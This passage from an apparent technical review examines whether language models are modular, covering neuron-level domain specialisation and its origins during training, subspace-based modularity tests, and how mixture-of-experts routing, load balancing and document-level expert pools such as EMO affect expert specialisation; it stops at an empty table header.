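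$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the activities of neuron $i$ on the original and alternative prompts. $M$ measures how strongly the model's output favors the original prompt's answer over the alternative's. Backpropagation gives the slope $\partial M/\partial z_i$, the rate at which $M$ changes as the neuron's activity rises. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.8 on the original prompt and 0.3 on the alternative, and the slope is 0.4. Its score is (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.4 = 0.2. A neuron whose activity differs greatly between the two prompts still scores zero if its slope is zero.

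The estimate is a linear approximation of each neuron's effect, so it can be wrong when the true effect is nonlinear. Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last position before the answer, summed them over a task's examples, and kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons. They included a task for a model only if the model got both halves of a pair right at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

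The models had 24 billion to 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is a mixture-of-experts model.

### Four domains in six models

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both top sets by the number in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set had 1,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 229 of them and two tasks in different domains about 58. Two sets picked at random would share only one, so even tasks in different domains overlap far more than they would by chance.

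When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps, the groups closely matched the four domains. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. The neurons for all four domains lay mostly in the same middle and late layers, though language also had many in the early ones.

Han and colleagues then tested whether the models needed these neurons. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a second task, replaced each neuron's activity on the second task's original prompt with its activity on that task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

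| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

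Formal reasoning raises the 25.9-point average considerably because it has the most tasks and so supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between same-domain and cross-domain damage was not statistically significant. Disturbing neurons from the other three domains lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop caused by disturbing the social neurons themselves.

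Language and reasoning, however, show a clear double dissociation. In an informal demonstration, Han and colleagues asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical errors but got the physics right when they switched off a larger set of language neurons, and it wrote fluently but got the physics wrong when they switched off physical-reasoning neurons.

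Han and colleagues also ran the overlap analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters. It did nearly as well as the larger models on language but failed at reasoning. Its tasks overlapped more within domains than across them, but this was mostly due to the language tasks. Without those, the difference was small and of borderline significance. They conclude that the four-way division depends on a model being able to do the tasks.

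The comparison shows that the prompts don't produce four clear groups in every model, but it is weaker evidence that learning the tasks creates the division. GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training as well as in skill. It also tended to give the same answer to both halves of a reasoning pair. Attribution patching identifies neurons that make the answers differ, so there may have been little for it to find.

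### How sharp is the division?

The main results are for the top 0.1% of neurons. Han and colleagues also tried other cut-offs, measuring overlap in all six models and accuracy in one model with 32 billion parameters. The chance column below shows the overlap of two sets drawn at random from all the neurons.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap by chance | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
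|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The division weakens as the sets grow. At 5%, overlap is only 1.4 times as high within domains as across them. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more for mathematical reasons, but chance accounts for only 2.6% here, so this can't be the main cause. The larger sets include many neurons that serve several domains. The models seem to have small groups of specialised neurons within a much larger shared network, rather than self-contained modules.

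The size of the damage also depends on how the experimenters disturb the neurons. Replacing the neurons' activity with activity from the alternative prompt pushes the model toward the wrong answer, whereas replacing it with average activity only removes information. In the same 32-billion-parameter model, switching to average activity reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Same-domain damage was still larger than cross-domain damage in every case, but the small losses suggest that the network can mostly perform these tasks without these neurons. Han and colleagues prefer the alternative-prompt method because averages can put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, which could cause damage unrelated to what the neurons normally do.

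Some of the overlap within domains could come from the wording of the tests. Seven of the nine physical tasks share one template, with two solved examples followed by a third case. Han and colleagues checked whether similar prompts could explain the groups they found. The best measure of similarity in meaning recovered the domains with an agreement of only 0.39, against 0.78 for the neurons. After they controlled for this measure, two tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than expected, though the effect was much smaller than when they controlled for cruder measures.

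These checks compare only the prompts. The scores come from the position just before the answer, where some neurons may be preparing to produce a certain kind of word, such as a number or the name of an emotion. Tasks with similar answers would then share neurons even if the reasoning behind them differed. Similar answers can't explain all of the sharing, since the logic tasks share a domain with arithmetic but have very different answers.

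The choice of domains also limits the conclusion. Han and colleagues picked tasks to represent four brain networks and set the algorithm to find four groups. The match shows that these domains are a good way to divide these 46 tasks. A different set of tasks might reveal other divisions that have no counterpart in the brain. Neuroscientists also haven't tested all 46 tasks on people, so some assignments to brain networks are educated guesses.

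### Does interference explain the result?

Brains may specialise because active neurons use a lot of energy, and using few of them for each task saves it. Han and colleagues still found specialisation in language models, whose loss contains no penalty for active neurons. They reasonably infer that specialisation doesn't require energy limits.

Han and colleagues propose that the need to avoid interference may be enough on its own to produce modules. Interference could arise during processing. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to parse the sentence, work out a suspect's motives and judge whether a bullet could have passed through a window. If these computations used the same neurons at the same moment, they could corrupt one another. Interference could also arise during learning, since a change to the weights that improves arithmetic might damage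 grammar if both use the same neurons.

The result for language fits this idea. Language neurons were the most specialised, and interference should be a particular problem for language because the model has to process it during every reasoning task. But the study never varies the amount of interference, so it can't test this explanation, and there are several reasons to doubt that interference is enough to produce specialisation.

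Qian and colleagues trained a small network to learn four unrelated functions at once, and it stayed mixed until they added noise or an equivalent penalty. If interference were enough to produce modules, it should have done so in that network without the noise or penalty. Signals can also share neurons without interfering, as they do in the mixed two-input network. So interference can favour separate neurons only when something else makes mixing a disadvantage, such as a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron individually.

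Interference during learning is most severe when a network learns tasks one after another, because nothing preserves its performance on the old task while training on the new one changes the weights. Language models, however, are trained on many kinds of text throughout. A change that improved arithmetic but ruined grammar would raise the loss on other examples, and later training steps would correct it.

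Finally, the agreement between brains and language models may be less informative than it looks. Han and colleagues compare it to wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds, but language models learn from text written by people. Writing about feelings differs from writing about sums in vocabulary, style and subject matter, so a model could learn the division from the text without facing the same problem as the brain.

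Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of one model on the same tasks and varying how often a passage requires two of the tasks at once. If interference causes the separation, tasks that often occur together should share fewer neurons than tasks that rarely do.

### Overlap before training

Han and colleagues examined finished models, so their results can't show when the pattern appeared. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model from scratch and ran attribution patching at every step. They used 14 tasks similar to those of Han and colleagues: eight on language, four on physical reasoning and two on social reasoning. For each task they kept the top 1% of neurons, or 983, and measured overlap as the share of these that two tasks had in common.

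Part of the pattern was present before training, mainly for two closely related grammar tasks. Both test whether a model uses the right form of a noun after words like "that" and "those", one with regular nouns ("that boy", "those boys") and the other with irregular ones ("that axis", "those axes"). In the untrained network, these two tasks shared 15.3% of their top neurons.

Li and Li used a baseline of 4.2% instead of the 1% that random sets would share. They argue that 1% is the wrong baseline because many tasks use the same neurons in the early layers whatever their content, so almost any pair would overlap more than chance predicts. The 4.2% is the average overlap, after one training step, between each of the two tasks and a third version with an adjective before the noun ("this bad dish", "these bad dishes"). The overlap in the untrained network was about 3.6 times this baseline.

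However, the adjective task is an odd choice of baseline. Roughly 40% of the top neurons for the other two tasks were in the first layer, but none of those for the adjective task were. If the baseline is meant to capture the early-layer neurons that tasks generally share, using the adjective task will make it too low.

The test sentences suggest a simple reason for both findings. In the regular and irregular tasks, the prompts differ in the last word before the answer, such as "that" or "those". The same change therefore enters the network at the same place in both tasks, and even random weights would respond to it similarly. In the adjective task, both prompts end in the same word, so a first-layer neuron that responds only to that word responds the same way to both. This may not be the whole explanation, because Li and Li found that inserting a random word before the noun did not remove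 the first-layer neurons, and they leave the cause open.

Earlier, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) had also found apparent specialisation without training. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, they showed faces and 15 other kinds of picture to an image network with random weights, and found neurons that responded selectively to faces. A selective response or an overlap between two tasks is therefore poor evidence that training has produced a module, unless researchers compare the trained network with an untrained one.

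During training, the overlap between the two grammar tasks stayed at about 13–16% for 17 steps and then rose in two jumps. In one run, the first jump added 6.7 percentage points at step 19 and the second 15.4 points at step 80, which took the overlap above 50%. A second run had similar jumps at steps 23–25 and 74–75. In the first run, the second jump was about 20 times the usual fluctuation in the opening steps, but only about six times the usual fluctuation over the whole run. The learning rate was rising throughout. Li and Li think it is unlikely to explain the jumps, because the rate grew faster than the jumps did, but they did not test a constant rate.

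The overlap persisted even though only about 10–22% of the neurons in the top sets at step 85 had been in them at step 1. Li and Li also report that 79% of the final neurons in one run and 53–64% in the other already had positive scores at the start, which they take as a sign that training amplified existing tendencies. But about half would have had positive scores by chance, so the 53–64% figures are weak evidence for this.

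Both jumps occurred only in language, the only domain the model was clearly learning. Its loss on the physical tasks barely fell, and except briefly, those tasks overlapped with one another no more than with tasks from other domains. This fits the GPT-2 result and suggests that domains separate only once a model is learning them.

Li and Li conclude that the need to avoid interference can't be the origin of the division, since part of it exists before learning. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. An overlap between two nearly identical grammar tasks in an untrained network is weak evidence about why grammar and physical reasoning use different neurons in a trained one. Their experiment also consists of only two runs of one small model, neither longer than 165 steps, whereas a full training run for this model takes 143,000. The two runs differed in numerical precision and possibly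 in other settings, so it's unclear why their results differed.

### Modules that single neurons do not reveal

All the overlap figures so far are based on counting neurons, so they would not reveal a separation like the one in the mixed two-input network. Saha and colleagues developed a way to look for such separations in real networks.

They define three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, each job has its own neurons. At the next level, each job has its own subspace after a rotation, as in the two-input example. The loosest level also allows stretching and skewing, within a limit. This helps when the directions for two jobs aren't at right angles. Suppose two signals $a$ and $b$ produce the activities

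$$h_1 = a + 0.8b, \qquad h_2 = 0.6b.$$

A rotation preserves the angle between the two signals, so it cannot put each on its own axis. But a general linear map can recover both, since $b = h_2/0.6$ and $a = h_1 - \tfrac{4}{3}h_2$. A network that is modular at a stricter level is also modular at the looser ones.

For each pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues trained a map that divided the network's activity into three blocks: one for each task and one for everything else. They trained the first two blocks so that each contained enough information to do its own task. To test the result, they set one block to zero at every moment while the network was running, mapped the activity back to the original neurons and measured accuracy. They scored the outcome with a double dissociation index:

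$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(T_1, T_2) - \max(C_1, C_2)\big)$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are the accuracy losses on the tasks that the two ablations target, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the losses on the tasks they are meant to spare. In one experiment, recurrent networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus with about 87% accuracy. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on motion and 3.6 on colour. Removing the colour block lowered it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28.

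Saha and colleagues also trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks from Yang and colleagues' set. They compared a task that requires responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The table shows the index for both kinds of network, along with the motion and colour networks, which also used tanh.

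| Level | Softplus, 11 tasks | Tanh, 11 tasks | Tanh, motion and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| Separate subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 | near 0 |
| Separate subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of the neurons varied much more in one of the two tasks than in the other, so separate neurons for each task were easy to find. In the tanh networks, only 30% did. Removing the most specialised neurons from the tanh networks damaged the other task so much that the index was zero, and a learned assignment of neurons to tasks raised it only to 0.08. After a rotation, however, the tanh networks showed a clear double dissociation.

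The two-input network suggests why softplus and tanh differ. Tanh barely changes small numbers, so it behaves almost like a linear unit in that range. Softplus, like the ReLU, treats positive and negative numbers very differently.

### Does a change of coordinates find modules or make the test too easy?

A flexible enough map might produce a separation in any network, in which case every network would meet the looser definitions. Saha and colleagues tested this in several ways. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching gave an index of about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01. When they tried to separate two tasks that share most of their computation, such as choosing the stronger stimulus with and without a delay, the best index at any setting was about 0.05.

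So the method doesn't find modules everywhere, and the cases where it finds none make sense. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar pattern in 20 recurrent networks trained on five decision tasks. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which required memory because it presented its options in sequence, used a nearly separate one. Networks seem to share resources between tasks unless the tasks need different computations.

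The increase from 0.37 to 0.47 is less informative because a more flexible map can, in principle, do at least as well as a stricter one. Saha and colleagues also started each general map from the best rotation and kept the best version found during training, and 0.47 is the highest result over all the settings they tried. The jump from 0.00 for neurons to 0.37 for rotations is more convincing because a rotation can't stretch or skew the activity. But it comes from a single pair of tasks, chosen because they have no computation in common. The controls with shuffled answers and random maps used other networks, and no control used an untrained network. An untrained control would be useful because Li and Li found overlap before training.

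Researchers also have to specify the two tasks in advance, so the method can confirm that a network separates motion from colour but can't discover what a network's modules are. Both tasks still depended on the third block, which holds everything else. Removing it lowered their scores by about 15 points each.

For pretrained image and language models, the evidence is weaker because Saha and colleagues checked only what information each block contained, not what happens when a block is removed. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, they looked for one block that represented a sentence's grammar and another that represented its meaning. Dividing up the neurons failed, but rotations worked fairly well and general maps worked better. This shows that grammar and meaning can be separated in the network's activity, but not that the network uses them separately.

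Their own motion and colour networks illustrate the gap. Using a standard method, they found a single direction that accounted for about 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion signal, and another that did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks could perform the task without those directions even though they carried the information.

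Han and colleagues found specialised neurons, while Saha and colleagues could not separate grammar from meaning by neurons, but these findings do not necessarily conflict. Han and colleagues put grammar and word meanings in the same domain, so they never claimed that the two use different neurons. The studies also measured different parts of the transformer. Han and colleagues examined neurons inside the feed-forward stages, where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Saha and colleagues mostly examined the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Nothing there acts on each number separately to the same degree, so there is less reason to expect a job to line up with particular numbers. A language model could therefore have specialised neurons within its layers while different jobs share the vectors passed between layers, each in its own subspace.

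## Do mixture-of-experts layers make a model modular?

Han and colleagues found separate neurons for language and reasoning in models that were not mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model seems more likely to be modular, because its designers divide it into experts before training. But they choose only the number of experts, and training determines what each one does. In standard models, an expert rarely corresponds to a subject such as law or biology. Developers can change the training so that groups of experts correspond to subjects, apparently with a small loss in overall performance.

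### How a token passes through the layer

A mixture-of-experts layer has $N$ experts and a router in place of the usual single feed-forward network. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, which gives one score per expert. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$s = Wx, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. If $K$ is the set of these experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

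$$y = \sum_{i \in K} p_i\,E_i(x) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j(x).$$

The second sum covers $m$ shared experts, which process every token regardless of its scores. Some models have one or two shared experts and others have none.

Take a layer with four experts and no shared ones, where $k = 2$ and the token's vector is $x = (1, 2)$:

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Probability | Expert's output | Contribution |
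|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | (1, 0) | (0.64, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.47) |
| C | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.09 | not computed | none |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.03 | not computed | none |

The layer's output is (0.64, 0.47). A token with the vector (2, 1) would score 4, −1, 3 and 1, so the router would send it to experts A and C instead. Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts, and the router selects experts separately for each token.

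The experts are distinct, but they are trained on a shared error. Let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output $y$. By the chain rule, the slope for the probability $p_i$ is $g \cdot E_i(x)$, and the slope for the expert's output is $p_i\,g$. The router's adjustments therefore depend on the experts' current outputs, and the experts' adjustments depend on the router's probabilities. When $g = (-1, 1)$, raising the first number in the output or lowering the second would reduce the loss. The slopes for the probabilities of A and B are −1 and 2, so a training step on this token raises A's score and lowers B's. It also changes the weights inside A and B, with a slope nearly three times as large at A's output as at B's, but not the weights inside C and D.

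### Why developers use experts

The main attraction of mixture-of-experts layers is that they save computation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described layers with up to thousands of experts, of which only a handful ran for each example. A model can therefore store far more than an ordinary one without more computation per token.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same 130 billion tokens. Both used about 1 billion parameters per token, which was all the ordinary model had, while the mixture-of-experts model had 14 billion in total. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the ordinary model scored 33.0% and the mixture-of-experts model 37.5%. The gain shows that extra parameters help even if most are idle at any moment, but it doesn't show that the experts do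 different jobs.

The drawback is that all 14 billion parameters must be in memory, because any token might need any expert. At two bytes each, they take up about 28 gigabytes. Developers of very large models spread the experts over many devices. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains that an even load in each computation step is then crucial for efficiency. If most tokens in a step need the same expert, the device that holds it does most of the computation while the others sit idle.

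### Balancing the load

Uneven use also harms learning, because a few busy experts can take over, just as one group can when groups of neurons compete. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss to the prediction loss:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the router's choices that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four equally used experts, each $f_i$ and $P_i$ is ¼ and the loss is 1. If every token goes to expert A and the router gives A an average probability of 0.7, the loss is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. Because $f_i$ is calculated by counting choices, it has no gradient, so training acts on this loss only through the probabilities, and it lowers them most for the busiest experts.

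The balancing loss's effect on specialisation depends on which tokens it is averaged over. During training, each device works on a micro-batch that often contains only a few documents. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most open-source training software calculated the loss within each micro-batch. This penalises specialisation by topic.

Suppose experts A and B handle all computer code, and experts C and D handle all legal text. The router sends each token to one expert and gives that expert a probability of 1. Over a batch that is half code and half law, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the load-balancing loss is 1. In a micro-batch of code alone, A and B get half each, so the loss is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2. The router can lower this loss only by sending code to the legal experts.

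Qiu and colleagues, some of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, made the devices share their counts so that the loss applied to a much larger and more varied batch. They compared the two methods on several models. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Total parameters and training tokens | Sequences balanced together | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
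|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | 4 | 41.6% | 13.6% | 8.17 |
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | 512 | 43.5% | 15.3% | 8.04 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 60.0% | 48.1% | 5.78 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 512 | 60.8% | 54.3% | 5.60 |

Specialisation rose along with performance. With small-batch balancing, the model used its experts in similar proportions for code, mathematics and literature, and no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in any of the three. With large-batch balancing, many experts received more than 20% of the tokens in mathematics. Switching to large-batch balancing added less than 3% to training time if configured well.

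A larger batch also gives a more precise estimate of how busy each expert is, which might have explained the improvement. Qiu and colleagues tested this by balancing over a small random sample drawn from the whole batch. The smaller model's perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch, so the variety of the text mattered rather than the amount. The experiment doesn't show that specialisation caused the better scores, because both may have followed from removing a constraint that sent tokens to unsuitable experts.

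Some developers balance the load by adjusting the router's choices directly instead of adding a loss, but in Qiu and colleagues' tests, this method also did worse on small batches than on large ones.

### Why small batches can hide the topic from the router

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They write each token's vector as $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where all tokens in a batch share $\mu$ and $\xi_t$ is specific to token $t$. The router's scores are $W\mu + W\xi_t$. The first term is the same for every token, so it pushes them all toward the same experts. Balancing counteracts this by making the entries of $W\mu$ nearly equal. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the ranking nor the softmax, so $\mu$ then has almost no effect on routing.

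If a batch contains a single document, the document's topic is part of what the tokens have in common. On this account, balancing within the batch trains the router to ignore the information it would need to specialise by topic. In a varied batch, the topic differs between tokens, so it is part of $\xi_t$ instead.

Their evidence from finished models is suggestive. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, the tokens' vectors become more alike but the router's scores do not, because the router suppresses the direction the vectors share. Trinity Mini, which uses no balancing loss, shows no such suppression. But its developers also used a different training algorithm, and its vectors don't become more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress.

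Another way to deal with the common direction is to remove it before routing. *Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) scored each expert by how much better it suited the current token than a running average of the layer's vectors. The experts' boundaries then matched linguistic structure more closely, and average accuracy on nine reasoning tests rose by 0.7 to 1.8 points. The method needs 2.9% more parameters and 2.6% more computation per token. Here too, more specialised experts came with better performance, although linguistic structure is not the same as subject matter.

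### What do the experts specialise in?

Some earlier studies of open models found experts for broad subjects such as coding, while others found that routing followed the token's identity or its role in the sentence. Mixtral, a model from 2024, showed little specialisation by subject, though its routing followed some token-level patterns. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think its experts specialised so little probably because its developers made them by copying the feed-forward network of a trained model, so they all started out the same.

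Studies from 2026 have not settled on one answer either. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that specialisation comes from the geometry of the model's vectors and not from anything particular to the router. The router is linear, so

$$\lVert Wx_a - Wx_b \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert\,\lVert x_a - x_b \rVert,$$

which means that tokens with similar vectors must receive similar scores. The reverse doesn't hold. In the four-expert example, the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) are some distance apart but both go to A and B.

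A vector depends on both the token and its context, in proportions that vary with depth. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sends the word "apple" to mostly the same experts whether the text is about daily life or programming. The overlap shrinks in later layers. Researchers are therefore likely to find experts for particular words in early layers, and may find experts for something more abstract in later ones.

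The results also depend on when researchers measure expert use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that unrelated prompts could activate almost the same experts in deep layers while the model processed them, but that the choice of experts diverged once the model began generating text. This makes one of the most striking claims against specialisation harder to interpret.

That claim comes from *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studied three models on nine groups of MMLU subjects. For each subject group and layer, the researchers listed the experts with the highest average routing weight. The overlap between two lists, on the measure that Han and colleagues used for neurons, averaged about 0.87 out of 1 for every model. If each list has eight experts, sharing seven would give only 0.78, so most pairs of lists were nearly identical. Wang and colleagues call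 the experts common to almost all subjects a "standing committee". Their examples suggest these experts handle grammar and the structure of an argument, while less-used experts supply knowledge of particular subjects.

However, they usually recorded the routing at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject, so part of the agreement may reflect the format. The finding is stronger evidence for a large common core than for the claim that the remaining experts do nothing distinctive.

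Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that experts had much narrower roles. They collected the passages in which each expert contributed most to the shared channel and asked a language model to describe what each expert's passages had in common. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, completed chemical names such as those ending in "-amine". Another closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. An expert in Qwen3 responded to the administrative geography of Iran. A second language model then used the descriptions to tell passages that activated an expert from passages that activated other experts, and it usually scored above 0.8 out of 1.

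Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than in whole subjects or single tokens. They tested 30 of the OLMoE descriptions on new sentences, and in most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to the predicted word. OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts for each token, so this result shows little more than that the router chose the expert. Still, the router would have chosen it only 12.5% of the time by chance. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out in 80% of cases, which is less impressive than it looks because chance alone would give 87.5%.

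Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary into groups and measured how far each expert's use of the groups differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 small groups than with 10 broad ones, which they treat as evidence that each expert has a narrow task. But merging groups can never raise this measure. Almost any expert would score higher with finer groups, so the comparison can't show that an expert's task is narrow.

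### One expert, many unrelated topics

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same experts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, most of which respond to something recognisable. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one topic, all 20 features would fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The experts' features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b.

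An expert therefore seems to cover a collection of small, mostly unrelated topics. This doesn't directly contradict Herbst and colleagues, who looked only at the passages where an expert's output was largest. An expert could perform one function in those passages and many others where its output is smaller.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixture. The first is small-batch balancing, which scatters each document's tokens over the experts. The second is that topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other, whereas closely related topics are often active at the same time. Han and colleagues proposed that avoiding interference leads a network to give each kind of job its own neurons. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the same pressure could instead favour experts that combine dissimilar topics. These experts would be separate parts of the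 network, but not specialists in any ordinary sense.

The boundaries of the experts may also be the wrong place to look. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined individual neurons inside the experts of six models. They measured a neuron's importance for a body of text by

$$I_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2},$$

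where $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activity at token $t$, $p(t)$ is the routing weight of its expert, and $w_i$ holds its outgoing weights. They kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each type of text, which included chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Two samples of the same type shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples of different types shared 15–24%.

Neurons that mattered for only one type of text were concentrated in certain experts. Between 13% and 23% of experts held an unusually large share of these neurons, and together these experts contained 66–83% of the total. The router also tended to send them more of the corresponding type of text. Yet most experts served several subjects, which could explain why some researchers found subject specialists and others did not.

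When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with longer written answers on the same subject, the sets of neurons overlapped by only 35% on average. Much of the difference between sets therefore comes from the format of the text rather than its subject. The study also has no ordinary transformer for comparison. Ordinary transformers have specialised neurons too, so the study can't show that dividing a layer into experts made the model's functions more separate.

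### Training experts to work in groups

The clearest practical test of modularity is to remove most of the experts and see whether the rest can still do a particular task. Standard models fail this test. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the 32 most relevant of 128 experts per layer for each subject, accuracy fell by about 10 points, and with 16 experts it fell by about 15. On MMLU, a 15-point loss would leave their standard model at about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A more elaborate method of choosing the experts didn't prevent the decline.

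Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had already tried to train a model that could run on a subset of its experts. They put experts in the attention stage as well as the feed-forward stage and added an objective that tied particular tokens to particular experts. But they compared it only with ordinary transformers. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce the method, it did no better than a standard mixture of experts and deteriorated badly with fewer than 40% of the experts.

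A router can also choose experts once for a whole sequence instead of separately for each token. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which this led to specialisation by subject, while token-by-token routing led to shallow specialisation in syntax. The disadvantage of whole-sequence routing is that every token in a sequence must use the same experts.

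EMO is a compromise between the two. It gives each document a shared pool of experts, and each token chooses its own experts from that pool. The router first calculates its usual probabilities $p_{t,i}$ for every token $t$ and averages them over the document's $T$ tokens:

$$\bar p_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,i}$$

The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the pool. The router then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the pool's probabilities to add up to 1, and picks the top $k$ experts for each token as before.

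In the four-expert example, suppose that $d = 3$ and that the averages for the document are 0.40 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.22 for D, so the pool consists of A, C and D. The token with the vector (1, 2) would normally use A and B, but B is not in the pool. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.84 for A, 0.11 for C and 0.04 for D, so the token uses A and C. Over many documents, experts that often share a pool learn to work together. Nobody labels the documents by subject, unlike in Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo, where developers train experts separately on chosen domains and then join them.

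Balancing expert use within small batches would have spread each document over many experts, which conflicted with the pools, and it made training unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore used the large-batch method of Qiu and colleagues, which requires experts to be used evenly across documents but not within each one.

They also drew a new pool size at random for each document, from 8 experts up to all 127 that the router could choose. In a shorter trial, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU when it kept 32 experts, but 33.6% with all 127. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 127. Apparently, experts trained with a fixed pool size had learned to work only in groups of that size. Rossigneux and Haroun saw a similar effect in their image classifier, where groups of neurons that had trained alone did badly when all were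 active.

### What EMO can do with fewer experts

The main model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token uses eight. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. For each subject, they then ranked the experts by average routing probability on a separate set of questions and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. For MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, these sets had at least 100 questions per subject.

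| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
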